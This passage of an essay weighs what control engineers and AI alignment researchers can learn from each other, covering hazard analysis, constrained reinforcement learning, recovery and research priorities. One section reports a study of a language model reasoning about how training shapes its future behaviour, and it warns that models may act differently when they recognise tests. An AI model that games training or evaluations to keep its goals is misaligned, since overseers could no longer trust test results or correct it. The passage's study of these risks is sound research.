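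Researchers have begun to apply Nancy Leveson's safety engineering methods to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses her hazard analysis to study the processes around a frontier model, such as input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident response. It argues that these processes could interact to produce behaviour that nobody would see by studying each one separately. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also calls for a system-level view but argues that engineers must adapt the method for AI.

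*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is more cautious. It treats the usefulness of Leveson's approach for AI as an open question and warns that a more detailed analysis makes people more likely to mistake passing it for being safe. Her approach favors removing a hazard over adding controls. For the bakery, this could mean a bank account that pays only suppliers the owner has registered in person. The owner would lose some convenience, but the thief's e-mail could no longer redirect a payment, whatever her phone displayed.

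That remedy works because the bakery can choose a narrower system. People can't as easily avoid the effects of general models that others release, and those models will have goals or tendencies whether or not "safe general-purpose AI" is a sensible phrase. Dobbe's argument is a strong warning against certifying a model in isolation, but researchers still need to study the model's goals and tendencies. The most persuasive evidence for the systems view would be a serious AI accident from a cause that an earlier hazard analysis had listed and the developer had ignored.

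### A field wider than existential risk

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that describing AI safety as closely tied to existential risk could exclude researchers who approach it differently, mislead the public about what the field covers, and make people who doubt predictions of existential risk resist safety measures.

The search found 383 papers, which shows that the wider field exists. Their most common concern was noisy or unusual data. Much of this breadth comes from the broad search terms, and few people would deny that engineers study robustness. It is harder to show that framing safety around existential risk drives researchers away or weakens support for safety measures. A count of published papers can't test that claim, because it omits people who left the field or never entered it.

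The review identifies work that more contact might improve. Researchers who develop and test algorithms often provide no rigorous guarantees. About a tenth of the papers prove properties of an algorithm, often without testing it. Real-world tests of robots and other physical systems remain limited. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that earlier work on safer learning agents mostly addressed technical difficulties, whereas newer studies explicitly try to align rewards with human goals. Their search closed in November 2023, so it misses most recent work on robots driven by foundation models.

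A wider definition can also cause confusion. In the review's classification, the most cited examples of work on "system misspecification" concern removing data from trained models and retraining them quickly. Conflict between an agent's goals and human preferences falls mostly under "lack of control enforcement". A reader who wants to know how much research addresses wrong objectives could easily look at the chart's bar for "system misspecification" instead.

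The same problem affects total article counts. ETO counts far more AI safety articles than Silva and Oduro, partly because its definition is broader. A minister who sees only ETO's count might conclude that researchers are covering the largest risks well. The Alignment Forum contributor who puzzled over "safe" policy improvement had a similar worry that neglect would go unnoticed.

This is a good reason for funders to report how much of their "safety" budgets goes to research on systems that might resist correction, but it is a weak argument against working together. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to diminish research on existential risk. A control engineer and an alignment researcher can share a project without agreeing on one name for everything they do.

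### The case for specialization

The specification for the braking filter was one sentence, "do not touch the wall", and the difficult mathematics came afterwards. For an assistant that advises millions of people, deciding what counts as harm is a large part of the problem, and a specialist in enforcing constraints may have little to contribute until that is done. On this view, alignment researchers are right to work on specifications and leave enforcement to others.

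*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* partly answers this by arguing that constraints can also make specifications easier to write. Designers usually adjust a reward by hand over several rounds, and the agent may exploit the result. The paper proposes stating each desired behaviour as a separate constraint and letting a Lagrangian method find the weights. Suppose the table-clearing arm has five requirements. A designer who tries four penalty weights for each has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations to test. With constraints, she sets five limits instead. She still needs a way to measure each behaviour, so the method helps prevent broken plates but is much less useful against deception.

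On the engineering side, researchers in much of control theory take the specification as given, but those in human-robot interaction have long tried to infer rewards from people.

A second reason for specialization is that general agents can reason about the process that trains and tests them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (October 2026) reported such reasoning in a language model. While reviewing ordinary evaluations for the safety organization Apollo Research, they noticed that the model occasionally considered whether training would reinforce its current action and so change how later versions behaved. They hadn't tried to elicit this, and the test environments didn't mention training. They guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards and tests during reinforcement learning.

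The goals that the model was protecting appeared to match what its developers wanted. The danger is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep those goals and pursue them later. Braking systems don't do this. If an engineer tests a system 3,000 times under realistic conditions without a failure, she can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses:

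$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test and in use. A model that recognizes tests can behave differently in them, and OpenAI writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. A test score can also mislead for simpler reasons. In Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well at not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect.

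Two papers weaken the claim that agent safety is an old problem. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem includes the effects of actions on the environment and the reward, but the policy update happens outside it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had to break some of the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning to formalize its problems. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents that keep generating new behaviour bring a distinct class of safety problems, including loss of predictability.

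Control theorists can answer that the £500 payment limit works even if the agent understands exactly how its developers trained it. But someone still has to find out whether the agent is trying to persuade the owner to raise the limit. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, because they may not be able to detect it from the finished model alone. Doing so requires knowing how language models learn, and a background in reachability would help little.

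### What each side misses

Alignment researchers could learn most from control engineers about recovery. In Pandya and colleagues' driving test, LlamaGuard's warnings came too late for a recovery policy to help much. A control engineer would first ask which states the car can still recover from. *Human-AI Safety* argues more generally that detecting an unsafe input is not enough unless the system can also respond to it. The driving test took place in a simulator, but it is the clearest case here of a failure that control engineers knew how to avoid.

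*Human-AI Safety* also argues that AI researchers lack a mature way to analyse how a system and its users affect each other over time. Safe RLHF, for example, covers only single-turn conversations.

Control engineers and roboticists often use crude models of people. When they can't predict someone well, they assume the worst, which makes the machine too cautious even in ordinary encounters. *Human-AI Safety* suggests making better predictions with generative models trained on large amounts of recorded human behaviour. A robot could then leave less room for a worker who is clearly walking away. How pessimistic these predictions should be is an open problem, and a wrong prediction would remove the margin that protects the worker.

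Safe RL researchers could also borrow the hidden score from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their benchmarks usually report only reward and the costs that the algorithm was told to limit, so they miss other harms. One place to start is the vase in Safety Gym, which carries no cost. Recording hits on it without showing them to the learning algorithm would take very little work, and would measure how each method treats objects it wasn't told to protect.

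### The value of one more researcher

No study compares what researchers achieve working between the fields with what they would have achieved within one. The successful transfers are encouraging, since Stooke and colleagues needed only a few lines of code and ReGuard protected three language models without retraining them. But these cases are a biased sample, because people rarely publish failed attempts.

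The value of adding a researcher also depends on how many people already work on the problem. Suppose every doubling of the number of researchers produces the same amount of progress. One more person in a group of 50 then adds about 20 times as much as one more in a group of 1,000, so the problem with 1,000 researchers would have to be 20 times as important for the two additions to be worth the same. The group sizes are invented and the rule is crude, but few people work in both fields, so this effect probably favours work that spans them. But a newcomer has to learn two literatures and may find that neither field's employers reward the work.

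Whether a joint project is worthwhile also depends on what the researcher would otherwise do. At least three of the 2026 papers on constrained RL address the same problem, an oscillating multiplier, and a fourth would probably add less than a good attempt to bring recovery methods to language-model agents. But a joint project could easily be a loss if it takes an alignment researcher away from detecting whether a model is reasoning about its own training, because control theory has no ready substitute for that work.

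The most promising problem for someone who knows both fields is how an agent should recover when something goes wrong. The cooling plant could return to its old controller and the car could brake, but an agent that has already sent half its e-mails and changed some of its owner's files has no standard safe state to return to. Defining one requires a control engineer's understanding of which actions can still be undone and an alignment researcher's understanding of what the owner would want restored.
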